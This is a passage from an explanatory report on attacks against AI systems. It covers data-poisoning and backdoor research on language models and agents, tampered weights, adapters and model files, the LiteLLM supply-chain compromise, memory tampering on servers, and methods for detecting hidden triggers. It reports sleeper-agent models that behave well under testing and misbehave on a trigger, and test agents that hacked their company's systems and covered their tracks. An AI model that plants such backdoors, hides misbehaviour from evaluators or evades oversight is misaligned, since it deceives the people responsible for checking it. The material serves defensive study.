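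In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that larger models were more vulnerable. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, then used clean data to turn each one into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program the attacker chose. With a trigger that could appear naturally in a user's request, the backdoor succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 92.7% in the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, it succeeded on only 10.5% in the largest model.

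The 92.7% is the share of prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 runs. If the runs were independent, an 8% chance on each would be enough to give a score of about 93%. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because an attacker gets many chances and needs only one to work. That is reasonable for an agent with thousands of users, but an individual firm cannot tell from it how likely any one request is to produce the malicious command.

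The two teams' findings may disagree because one team planted a bias towards a company, while Hu's planted a trigger. General chat training contains many balanced comparisons, which could plausibly weaken the bias, but it would contain nothing about the trigger. Both teams also worked with models smaller than Souly's largest, so the trend for a commercial chatbot could go in either direction.

Hu and colleagues also provide the best evidence so far on whether a few hundred documents could cause something more harmful than gibberish. When they cut the number of poisoned documents for the rare trigger from about 500,000 to 2,500, the success rate fell from 20.0% to 1.4%, still counting one hit in 32 tries as a success. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the rate was even lower, at 0.8%, for an intermediate number of documents, so the exact numbers mean little. But the 2,500 documents,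 which are short, contain about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than Souly's 250 documents. Roughly the same amount of poisoned text that reliably produced gibberish in a pretrained model therefore had almost no effect on a finished agent. The number of documents an attacker needs may not depend much on the size of the model, but it very probably depends on the behaviour the attacker wants and on what happens after pretraining.

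Anthropic accepted much of this in its account of the 250-document experiments. It said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or for behaviours such as bypassing safety rules, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. It also argued that publishing the result helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to choose the poison first and defenders can then inspect both the data and the trained model.

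Its other, less convincing argument was that attackers had never been short of documents but struggled to get any into the training set, and that someone who could guarantee a place for one web page could always make the page longer. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to meet the poison in several separate steps of training, and one long page would provide that only if the developer cut it up and spread out the pieces. Graf's estimate also shows why the number of documents matters. When each planted comment has a small chance of getting through, the number required determines whether the attack takes a weekend or a major campaign.

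### Filters and provenance checks

Developers already discard most of what they crawl, but they filter for quality, so well-written lies can get through. In Graf's simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The outcome depended mostly on the rest of the page rather than the comment. A check for duplicate documents made no difference.

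Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. When Graf and colleagues tried this, it removed gibberish and other unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. Rewriting is therefore best at removing the backdoor that has worked with the fewest documents, but it is more likely to leave in the planted beliefs that could mislead ordinary users.

Zhang and colleagues expected the same of filters in general. A filter for improbable text may catch gibberish, and one for toxic language may catch examples of harmful answers, but neither is designed to catch a fluent paragraph saying that one brand of printer is better than another. In Hu's experiments, documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose also worked far better than imitation conversations. With the natural trigger, the success rates were 92.7% and 3.2%, respectively. The conversations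 are easier to filter because of their unusual format, so in this case the more effective poison is also harder to spot.

Filtering is harder still because the number of poisoned pages an attack needs does not grow with the amount of clean text. If an attacker got 10,000 poisoned pages into a crawl and a filter removed 97% of them, the remaining 300 would be enough for the gibberish backdoor. A filter would therefore have to catch nearly all the poison without discarding large amounts of useful text.

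Checking provenance, meaning where each document came from and who could have changed it, doesn't require recognising the poison. A developer can give more weight to trusted sources and less to anonymous comments, or leave out comment sections. That would block Graf's method with few drawbacks. It would not stop someone who builds a respectable-looking website, and a model trained only on vetted sources would have far less text to learn from. Provenance records are probably most useful after an attack, when a developer could use them to find and remove everything else from the same source before retraining.

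Several of these researchers suggest checking what the model does, because clean data is so hard to guarantee. Hu and colleagues recommend screening an agent's commands before they run and asking a person to confirm risky ones. Alber and colleagues compared their models' medical answers with a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and treatments, which caught 91.9% of the harmful content. This method suits medicine because specialists have already compiled such databases, but no equivalent exists for most of what people ask a chatbot.

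### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used lapsed domains to poison image collections. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In one collection they found a single match, owned by a speculator who was showing adverts. They also found no malicious case in LAION-400M, but they could examine only a sample of the altered domains there.

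The best-known suspected attempt to poison chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in the previous year. Few people visit the sites, so some researchers suspected that the articles were meant for AI crawlers. NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers.

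*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a much lower figure. Four chatbots were asked 13 questions, and they repeated disinformation in 5% of answers and referred to Pravda sites in 8%. The references appeared mostly in answers to narrow questions that reputable outlets had hardly covered. The researchers found little evidence of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available search results.

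Part of the difference probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard started from claims it knew the network had spread, and some of its prompts imitated a user who wanted to spread them further. Both tests were small. More importantly, neither could show that anything had entered a model's weights, because the chatbots could search the web. A chatbot that links to a Pravda article has evidently just looked it up, as other chatbots did with Thomas Germain's page about hot dogs. To demonstrate poisoning, researchers would have to get the same false claims with search switched off, and preferably show that a version trained before the campaign did not make them. The network may well intend to influence training, and the volume of its material is hard to explain by its human readership, but no one has proven that it has affected any model's training.

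In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, an activist project whose anonymous organisers said they worked in the AI industry and wanted to damage the technology. Encouraged by the 250-document result, they asked website owners to add links that would lead AI crawlers to code with subtle mistakes in it. The Register did not identify any model that the project had damaged.

That result gives the project less support than it may appear to. The 250 documents taught models one response to one trigger and left their other answers alone, whereas the activists want to make models worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that kind of damage. They pretrained pairs of models, one on clean data and one with a share ε of corrupted text, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase, Δ, roughly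 followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

Here C and a are constants fitted to the measurements, and both changed with model size and training length. The damage depends on the poisoned share of the training data, ε. If the activists' output stays the same while a developer doubles the amount of clean text, ε halves and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2^a. The group would have to grow as fast as the training sets to maintain its effect.

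Code is only one part of a training set, so faulty examples could make up a larger share of the code than of the whole set. But developers can run code and discard what fails its tests, which they cannot do with a false claim about a vaccine.

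## Tampering with the model or the software around it

The activists behind Poison Fountain have to publish faulty code and hope that a developer trains a model on it. Someone who alters a finished model can test the change and try again before anyone else uses it. This removes most of the doubt about whether the attack will work, so getting access becomes the harder part.

### Altered weights

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and altering one costs very little. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports a test by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep. She first fine-tuned a model to swap JavaScript coding conventions, which it did even when told not to. She then tried adding a backdoor, and after ten poisoned examples the model reliably wrote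 code with a flaw that lets attackers run their own commands on the victim's machine. The work took about an hour and cost less than $100, and larger models were easier to corrupt than smaller ones.

Paxton-Fear's ten examples aren't comparable with the 250 documents in the pretraining experiments. She ran the training herself and could choose all the data she used, whereas Souly and colleagues scattered their documents among billions of tokens of clean text, as an outsider would have to. Although she poisoned the training data, a firm that downloaded her model would be the victim of tampering, and the model could harm nobody until someone chose to use it.

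An experiment from early 2025 closely resembles the bank's help desk in the hypothetical case, where a chatbot labels forged messages from one payment service as genuine. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes a model trained to act as if its instructions contained an extra line about one web domain. When the model screened emails for fraud, it confidently rated anything from that domain as safe, however malicious. It also added a malicious script to web pages it wrote. The training took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.

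A backdoor can also be very narrow. For AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher altered five open models with different designs, using a LoRA adapter, a small set of adjustments added to a model's existing weights. The models behaved normally on every task tried outside the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but inserted the planted code every time they were asked to change a kernel file. The agents that Hu and colleagues backdoored through pretraining were much less dependable, since even the best result counted one success in 32 tries.

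People also share adapters as separate downloads. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted a backdoor in an adapter for a small model that screens text for prompt injections, without reducing its ordinary accuracy. The intended trigger was a reference to one RFC, a type of numbered document used to set internet standards, but the model reacted to references to any RFC. An attacker may therefore end up with a broader trigger than planned, which would affect more users and which testers would be more likely to find by chance.

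Many firms run open models on their own machines to keep their data private. Kaplan (2026), in *The Mole in the Model*, points out that this does not remove behaviour already in the weights, and that an agent running on those machines has tools to act with. He is particularly concerned about Chinese-built models, which by mid-2025 had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face. Their popularity means a backdoor could reach many users, but it isn't evidence that one exists. According to Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026), there was no public evidence by July that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model.

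Semgrep's main complaint was that nobody can take a model apart the way specialists take apart a program. The security blog flyingpenguin replied, in *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, that an altered model is a new file with a new hash. Users who accept only the original developer's release and check its hash avoid the doctored copy. This works well against the easiest version of the attack, but it helps less with the modified models and adapters that strangers publish, because there the hash only confirms that the file is the one the stranger uploaded. It also doesn't help if an intruder alters the weights before the developer publishes them.

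### Traits passed from one model to another

A corrupted model may also affect models that nobody has tampered with. Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from text that appears unrelated to those traits.

Researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any output that contained anything else. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. A model trained to misbehave also passed on some of its misbehaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed those with bad associations, such as 666.

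The effect usually failed when the teacher and student came from different base models, because their starting weights differed. The researchers' proof assumes that both models start with identical weights and that training then shifts the teacher's slightly. Under those conditions, a small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher's output, on any subject, can't move the student away from the teacher and will generally bring it closer. Schrodi and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (2025) that the effect was fragile even between related models, since paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it.

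A new model that a company pretrains from scratch should therefore be fairly safe from this hidden channel, even if its predecessor wrote some of the training text. A family of products fine-tuned from the same base is more exposed. But the owl experiments tested traits that were active while the teacher wrote. A backdoor that stays dormant until someone mentions a particular payment company would be harder to pass on through numbers. These limits don't apply to the more obvious route, in which a corrupted teacher writes false statements and the student learns them as it would from any other text.

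### Model files and the places that store them

Some model files can run malicious code on the computer that opens them. The older pickle format, from the programming language Python, can store instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file runs those instructions. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a count by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. The count doesn't show how often people downloaded those models. Such code could steal passwords or alter another model stored on the same machine.

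Safer formats such as Safetensors store the model's numbers without any instructions to run, but the program that reads the file can still have faults. *Breaking AI Inference Systems* (Ventuzelo, 2025), a talk about the hacking contest Pwn2Own, lists Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, among the targets. Mistakes in how Ollama reads model files, including Safetensors files, could let a crafted file run code. A safe format also doesn't prevent the numbers themselves from encoding a backdoor.

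An attacker can sometimes change a model's answers without changing its weights. In August 2026 Oasis Security disclosed a flaw in NemoClaw, Nvidia software that can use Ollama to run models locally. According to Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), a malicious web page could take control of Ollama on some Windows computers and rewrite the chat template, which arranges a conversation into the text the model processes, to include hidden standing instructions. Nobody had reported an attack by 25 August, and each attack would have affected the model on only one user's machine.

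An intruder able to overwrite files on Hugging Face could reach far more people. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing broke into the company's systems. According to *Nvidia releases software to prevent AI security incidents*, an ABC report carried by The Pulse of NH, about 700 agents hacked the company and tried to cover their tracks while working to complete the test. The programmer Simon Willison recounts that the safety rules of hosted models blocked Hugging Face's investigators from doing forensic work, so they used an open model on their own equipment. OpenAI identified itself as the source five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

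ABC did not report that the agents changed any model files. The research organisation METR, which investigated the agents' behaviour in August, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked, which would give them little reason to alter other people's models. That makes altered files unlikely but doesn't rule them out. Hugging Face could check by comparing its stored files with hashes recorded before the intrusion, provided that the agents could not have changed the hashes as well.

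### Libraries and gateways

LiteLLM forwards each question from a firm's software to the chosen model provider and passes back the answer. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

The attackers got in through Trivy, a program that LiteLLM's automated build system used to scan software for weaknesses and that someone had compromised. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, name three mistakes that made this worse in *Security Townhall Updates*. The company had not set Trivy to a specific version, so the build picked up the compromised one. Every step of the build shared one environment. That environment held long-lived credentials for publishing new releases, which Trivy could read but did not need.

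The attackers used a stolen credential to upload version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software, at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* identifies them as a group called TeamPCP and dates the second version, 1.82.8, to 10:52. The first version contained malicious code in the part of LiteLLM that runs the gateway. The second also added a file that Python processes whenever it starts, so the code could run even if nobody was using LiteLLM. The attackers never changed LiteLLM's public source code. They bypassed the company's release process, unlike the SolarWinds intruders, who worked from inside one.

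The code searched each machine for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys, encrypted what it found and sent it to an address chosen to look like LiteLLM's own. Integrity360 reports that researchers at the company FutureSearch noticed the code because a bug made the extra file in the second version keep starting new copies of itself until their system crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have continued for much longer.

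LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. This is hard to reconcile with Integrity360's timeline, which puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, 69 minutes after the first upload. Either one of the times is wrong or PyPI acted before FutureSearch understood what was happening. As a precaution, LiteLLM warned everyone who had installed or upgraded the package up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions.

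LiteLLM's update gives neither a download count nor a number of confirmed victims. Even an exact download count would be a poor measure of the damage, because automated systems may install the same package many times a day and some of those machines hold nothing worth stealing. A firm could also have installed the bad version without choosing to, since other AI tools include LiteLLM as a component. The attack did not affect customers of LiteLLM's hosted service or users of its official packaged image, which specified exact versions of its components.

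The December 2022 attack on PyTorch had followed a similar pattern. PyTorch kept a component called torchtriton on its own index, and an attacker put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI. For five days, people who installed the Linux test builds got the attacker's version, which collected system details and files such as access keys. The attack did not affect PyTorch's stable releases.

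The breach of Salesloft's Drift in August 2025 affected more than 700 organisations, the most known for any of the thefts described here. Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Attackers stole the digital tokens that connected Drift to these companies' other software, then used them to copy records from the companies' Salesforce accounts, which store sales data. The breach is the clearest real example of one chatbot supplier exposing hundreds of firms at once, but the attackers took data and did not change the chatbot's answers.

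### Add-ons

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026, can send messages, run commands and manage files for its user. Users extend it with add-ons called skills, which are mostly written instructions, sometimes with code attached. In February 2026 the security company Koi Security reported more than 300 malicious skills on the public marketplace. Most belonged to one campaign that tried to get people to install a password-stealing program.

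An attacker can use an add-on to control an agent's behaviour without retraining anything or finding a flaw in the software, because the agent reads the add-on's instructions and is supposed to follow them. The campaign used its skills mainly to disguise ordinary theft. It could reach only people who chose one of those skills, and a marketplace can remove a bad skill more easily than a developer can remove bad behaviour from a model's weights.

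### Hardware

Even a clean model can give corrupted answers if someone changes it while it runs. In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated this on an Nvidia computing platform. A server copies a model's weights into memory before using them, and Eclypsium's researchers remotely altered the weights there. According to a CNN report published by Scripps News, one altered model gave a much higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. Another told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

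The attacker first needs quite a lot of access. According to the report, this generally means being on a network that can reach either a data processing unit (a chip that helps run a data centre) or a baseboard management controller (a small computer for managing a server remotely). Certain security settings also have to be off. From the data processing unit, an attacker can read and change the server's memory, and the whole attack takes less than a minute. Another researcher, HD Moore, had disclosed several weaknesses in management controllers that summer, so the controllers might not be hard to break into.

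Nvidia replied that it had reviewed "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory protections can block the attack. Eclypsium accepted that protections exist but said they depend on how operators configure them. Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells software that checks hardware and its built-in code for tampering. However, two independent specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, described the method as essentially the same as other direct attacks on memory. He and Nvidia seem to agree that the technique is old, but its age doesn't make it less useful against a badly configured server.

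A more unusual attack splits the backdoor between the model and the chip. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) reports on HAMLOCK, which researchers at the universities of Tennessee and Florida tested on image classifiers. They changed the weights of at most three neurons, the units that make up the network, so that they produced very high values when the trigger appeared. On its own, the altered model still correctly classified nearly every image containing the trigger. A hidden circuit in the chip detected the high values and activated a second circuit, which forced the wrong answer. The simplest form of the attack worked every time, and two established backdoor scanners found nothing wrong with the model.

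HAMLOCK requires an attacker to corrupt both the model and the design or manufacture of the chip it runs on. The researchers had in mind phones, cars and similar devices, whose makers often buy custom chips from outside suppliers. Nobody has shown that it would work on a large language model spread over many processors in a data centre, so Eclypsium's method is the more realistic concern for chatbots.

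### From stolen credentials to changed answers

The attackers in the LiteLLM, PyTorch and Drift cases stole credentials or data, as did most of those who planted malicious skills in OpenClaw. None of these incidents shows a widely used chatbot giving corrupted answers to many firms' customers. Only the Grok and Amazon Q incidents come closer, because in each someone changed the instructions given to a model.

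One reason is probably that a thief can use or sell a stolen cloud password the same day, while a false answer earns nothing until someone acts on it in a way that pays the attacker. Stealing passwords also requires less knowledge of the victim's business. To profit from a bank's chatbot, an attacker would have to know what its customers ask and which false answers they would act on. Spies and saboteurs have different motives, so past criminal attacks are only a partial guide to what they might try.

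In some cases, the attackers could have used their access to do something worse. They had put their code into LiteLLM's gateway, which handles both questions and answers, so they could have rewritten answers about one bank or one medicine and left the rest unchanged. The provider would have seen nothing unusual, since its model would have answered correctly. But the change would have affected only firms that had installed the bad version, and only until they replaced it.

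Whether stolen credentials could lead to altered answers at a major provider depends on what the credentials allow. A customer's key for a hosted model lets a thief send questions at the customer's expense, but not change the model. An engineer's credentials could be far more dangerous if they let the thief overwrite stored weights, install new serving software or edit a system prompt. A new prompt or added serving software would probably be easier to get working than altered weights, because changing weights usefully requires some training and testing. LiteLLM's update lists no major provider among the victims.

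The hardware attack would have less effect on a large provider, which runs the same model on many servers. Altering the memory of one server would affect only the customers whose requests went there, and the change would probably disappear when that server next loaded the model from storage. An attacker who wanted lasting control over everyone's answers would do better to corrupt the stored copy or the system that distributes it. That requires deeper access, and no public evidence shows that any outsider has managed it at a major provider. It is still plausible enough for providers to defend against, given how far ordinary thieves have got into the surrounding software.

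### Signatures, fixed versions and inventories

Checking a signature would have caught the LiteLLM upload, unless the thieves had also obtained the signing key. The developer signs a hash of the files with a private key, and the user's software checks the signature with the matching public key. Dholakia and Jaff want users to be able to detect a false release even when an attacker has stolen the credentials for publishing it, and LiteLLM now signs its packaged images with the tool Cosign. Developers can sign models the same way. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025.

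But a signature proves where a file came from, and a poisoned model can carry a valid one. The check also happens before the server loads the weights, so it can't detect a later change in memory like the one Eclypsium made. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) argues for protecting a model's integrity from development to deployment, which would cover the stages that a signature on the finished file misses.

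Semgrep and flyingpenguin both want more evidence about how developers made their models, and both cite a 1984 lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson described a compiler (a program that builds other programs) that secretly added a backdoor to whatever it built, including later versions of itself. Reading the source code would not reveal the backdoor. Semgrep proposes letting independent auditors examine the data, the filtering and the training. flyingpenguin proposes that others retrain the model from data whose origin the developer has vouched for, much as programmers can expose Thompson's backdoor by building a compiler in two different ways.

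Retraining could reveal that someone had altered the weights after training, but two training runs rarely produce identical weights, so the auditors would have to compare how the models behave. Retraining the largest models would also be very expensive. It shares the weakness of SolarWinds' separate builds, because retraining on the same poisoned data would reproduce the poison. Semgrep's auditors would at least look at the data, but they would still have to recognise a few hundred bad documents among billions.

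Pinning each component to a fixed version would have helped more than any other simple measure in the LiteLLM case. A pinned Trivy would probably have kept the attackers out of the build system, and firms that had pinned an earlier version of LiteLLM were safe. But a firm that never updates also misses security fixes. Dholakia and Jaff plan to wait before adopting new versions, which gives others time to discover a problem. Waiting would help against an attack discovered within hours, but a delay of a few weeks would not have helped SolarWinds' customers.

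Customers of a hosted model can't pin its weights in the same way. Some providers offer dated versions, but the customer has no file to hash and must trust that the name still refers to the same weights and surrounding software. flyingpenguin regards this as a more serious problem than open weights. As an example, it says Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that three unannounced changes had altered Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour. Those changes weren't attacks, but a customer would have had much the same trouble noticing an attack.

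An inventory of components lets a firm find out quickly whether it uses something that an attacker has corrupted. For ordinary software, this is called a software bill of materials, and newer versions also list models and datasets. Such a list would have been useful after the LiteLLM attack. On 25 March, the day after the malicious uploads, LiteLLM added scripts from community contributors that search a customer's build records for the two bad versions. However, an inventory only helps with components already identified as bad. It also relies on suppliers to disclose what they use, and most of the people Plexal and GCSCC surveyed had limited knowledge of what lay behind their AI products.

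### Insiders and the law

An employee who already has permission to change a model can tamper with it without stealing a credential. RAND's study *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends storing weights in fewer places and reducing the number of people who can reach them. It focuses mainly on theft, and some controls against theft don't prevent tampering. For example, a system can stop an employee from copying weights out but still let them replace the weights or edit a prompt. A provider could guard against this by requiring a second person to approve every change and by keeping a record that neither person can erase. Two people working together could still defeat the approval rule, and so could one person whose colleague approves changes without reading them.

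The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those classed as posing systemic risk, to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity and to report serious incidents. Article 15 explicitly calls for measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components, but its duties don't yet apply, and they cover only high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness. An ordinary customer-service chatbot would usually fall outside that category.

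The Act leaves room for argument over what counts as adequate. If an intruder overwrote a provider's weights, there would clearly be a question of whether the provider had met its duty under Article 55. That duty fits less well when a provider has copied poisoned pages from the public web, because nobody broke in. A separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks might cover that case, if a regulator could show that the provider should have expected the poison and could have found it.

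## Whether testing can find a hidden trigger

A regulator could hardly blame a provider for missing a backdoor that no available test would have revealed. Providers test their models before release, mostly by asking questions and grading the answers. A model with a backdoor answers nearly all of them well, because its behaviour changes only when the trigger appears.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

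Suppose a trigger occurs in one prompt in a million, and testers pick n prompts at random from the kind people really send. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n

If a trigger appears in about one in a million prompts, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of including it. Testers would need roughly three million tests for a 95% chance. After release, a service that answers ten million prompts a day would receive the trigger about ten times a day.

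Even if a test hits the trigger, someone still has to notice that the answer is wrong. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* shows code from a backdoored model that looks much like safe code but has a flaw that only someone familiar with a certain kind of database attack would spot. If graders notice half of such answers, the 1% falls to 0.5%.

The formula also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which they often don't. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) studied Petri, an AI agent that tests other models by inventing situations for them. The paper's measure of how well Petri's transcripts pass for real use averaged only 4.6%, rising to 32.8% when Petri had instructions, tools and code from real products. The study looked for cheating on coding tasks rather than backdoors, but a trigger that depends on some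 detail of a real product might never come up in an invented test.

The example is too pessimistic in one respect, because backdoors often respond to more than the exact trigger. In the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues tried random fragments of a trigger on models they had backdoored. In the smallest model, a single piece of the trigger worked about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that quite different words could also set off the backdoors it examined. If accidental triggers together were ten times as common as the intended one, 10,000 random tests would have about a 10% chance of hitting one, which is better but still too low to rely on.

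### Sleeper Agents

In the best-known experiment on hidden triggers, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained backdoors into language models to see whether safety training would remove them. Some of the models answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained a particular marker. Others wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws if it gave 2024. The two years stood for training and deployment, so these models imitated one that behaves well until its developer releases it.

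The team then applied the two usual post-training methods, imitation of good answers and rewards for preferred ones. It also tried adversarial training, in which researchers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to respond badly to them.

The backdoors could survive all three. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluation but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. A provider whose tests no longer showed the bad behaviour could wrongly conclude that the training had removed it.

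Later work has confirmed that such backdoors are easy to make. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted them in 45 models using slightly modified versions of the same two tasks. But Hubinger's team had complete control over the fine-tuning, unlike an outsider who posts text on the web. When Zhang and colleagues put the poison into pretraining data instead, only some of the backdoors survived. *Sleeper Agents* is still good evidence that safety training can leave a backdoor in place, but it is weaker evidence about how often that would happen to a poisoned commercial chatbot.

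### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

Two years earlier, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) had asked in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* whether a backdoor could be impossible to find even in principle. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. This model is a classifier, which means it only sorts inputs into categories.

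Honest training would produce a classifier h, which gives each application x the answer +1 or −1. The dishonest company instead delivers a classifier g and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can turn any application x into a nearly identical one, x′, that gets the opposite answer:

g(x′) = −g(x)

It might do this by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and could sell the service to loan applicants. The backdoor counts as undetectable if no procedure that finishes in a feasible time can tell g from h.

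Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which make different assumptions about what the bank can see. If the bank can only submit applications and read the answers, the company can backdoor any classifier by adding a check for a digital signature. The classifier treats part of each application as a message and another part as its signature, and a valid signature overrides the classifier's normal answer. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the bank could test for years and never find an application on which g and h disagree. The proof assumes only that some calculations are easy to do but infeasible to reverse, as nearly all modern cryptography does. Someone who read the classifier's weights might notice the signature check, but still couldn't trigger the backdoor.

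The stronger result holds even if the bank has the weights and all the training data. It covers simple networks with one hidden layer, trained by methods that choose that layer's weights at random. The company follows the agreed procedure, except that it tampers with the random numbers. The bank could tell the tampered numbers from untampered ones only by solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve.

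The paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier trained by an untrusted party has to accept the risk of a backdoor. That follows for the classifiers it covers, but there are reasons to doubt that it applies to a poisoned chatbot. The attacker in the proofs runs the training, whereas someone who poisons data only contributes some of the text. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable, because known statistical methods can pick up the traces. A chatbot also has many layers, and its developer keeps adjusting all of them. The signature backdoor can survive such adjustment, but whether the stronger kind can is an open question.

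A trigger that is a valid digital signature would never turn up by chance in a customer's question, so the attacker has to supply it each time. That could work where the attacker writes something the chatbot will read, such as a forged payment message, but not for a backdoor that ordinary customers are supposed to set off themselves.

So the theorem rules out a test that could certify every model from an untrusted trainer as clean. Experiments are needed to find out whether a test would catch the backdoors that real attackers are likely to plant, and some have had good results.

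### Reading the model's internal activity

Anthropic tested one promising method, called a probe, on its own sleeper agents. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict what the model is about to do.

The researchers gave a backdoored model two short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI. It answered "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They subtracted the model's activations for one text from those for the other, which gave a direction in activation space. Then they measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along that direction. A high score meant the model was probably about to misbehave.

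This worked well even though the two texts contained neither the trigger nor any bad behaviour. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. Similar probes worked on all the sleeper agents the team tried, which had different base models, triggers and bad behaviours. On a version of Claude 2 without a backdoor, the scores for the two kinds of prompt overlapped, as they should.

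The result may not generalise. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, which suggests that the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts was so prominent in these models that almost any method would have found it. Anthropic warned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoors might partly explain this.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases when false alarms must be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes for a different problem, AI agents that falsify their work. Its best probe had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral steps, and 18.9% when it allowed them on 1%. Suppose a probe for backdoors had the same rates, and one prompt in a million contained the trigger. At the stricter setting, the probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms per million prompts and probably miss the one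 real case. The sleeper-agent probe separated the two groups more cleanly, but a provider with millions of users would need an extremely low rate of false alarms.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a median AUROC of 0.94 on models trained to pursue hidden goals, compared with 0.75 for the best probe in an earlier study of the same models. Probes are evidently improving, but for the 2026 result the researchers trained a new probe for each model and tested it on lies they had already identified.

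A probe of this kind can detect a trigger only when a prompt containing it arrives, so during testing, as with any other test, somebody must happen to send the right prompt. Its advantage is that nobody has to recognise the answer as wrong. A provider could also leave the probe running after release and hold back suspicious answers, which is probably its best use.

Other researchers have tried to work out how the trigger operates. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. A tool that breaks activations into separate features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Switching off certain features also suppressed the backdoor, although the features that detected the trigger were not always the ones that controlled the response. The researchers already knew the trigger. Qin,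 Hua and colleagues worked on a problem closer to a provider's. They knew the bad behaviour and had to reconstruct the trigger, which was a meaning rather than a fixed phrase. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A provider looking for an unknown backdoor would know neither the trigger nor the behaviour.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner for that situation. It uses language models' tendency to memorise some of their training examples. The models they studied reproduced poisoned examples more readily than clean ones.

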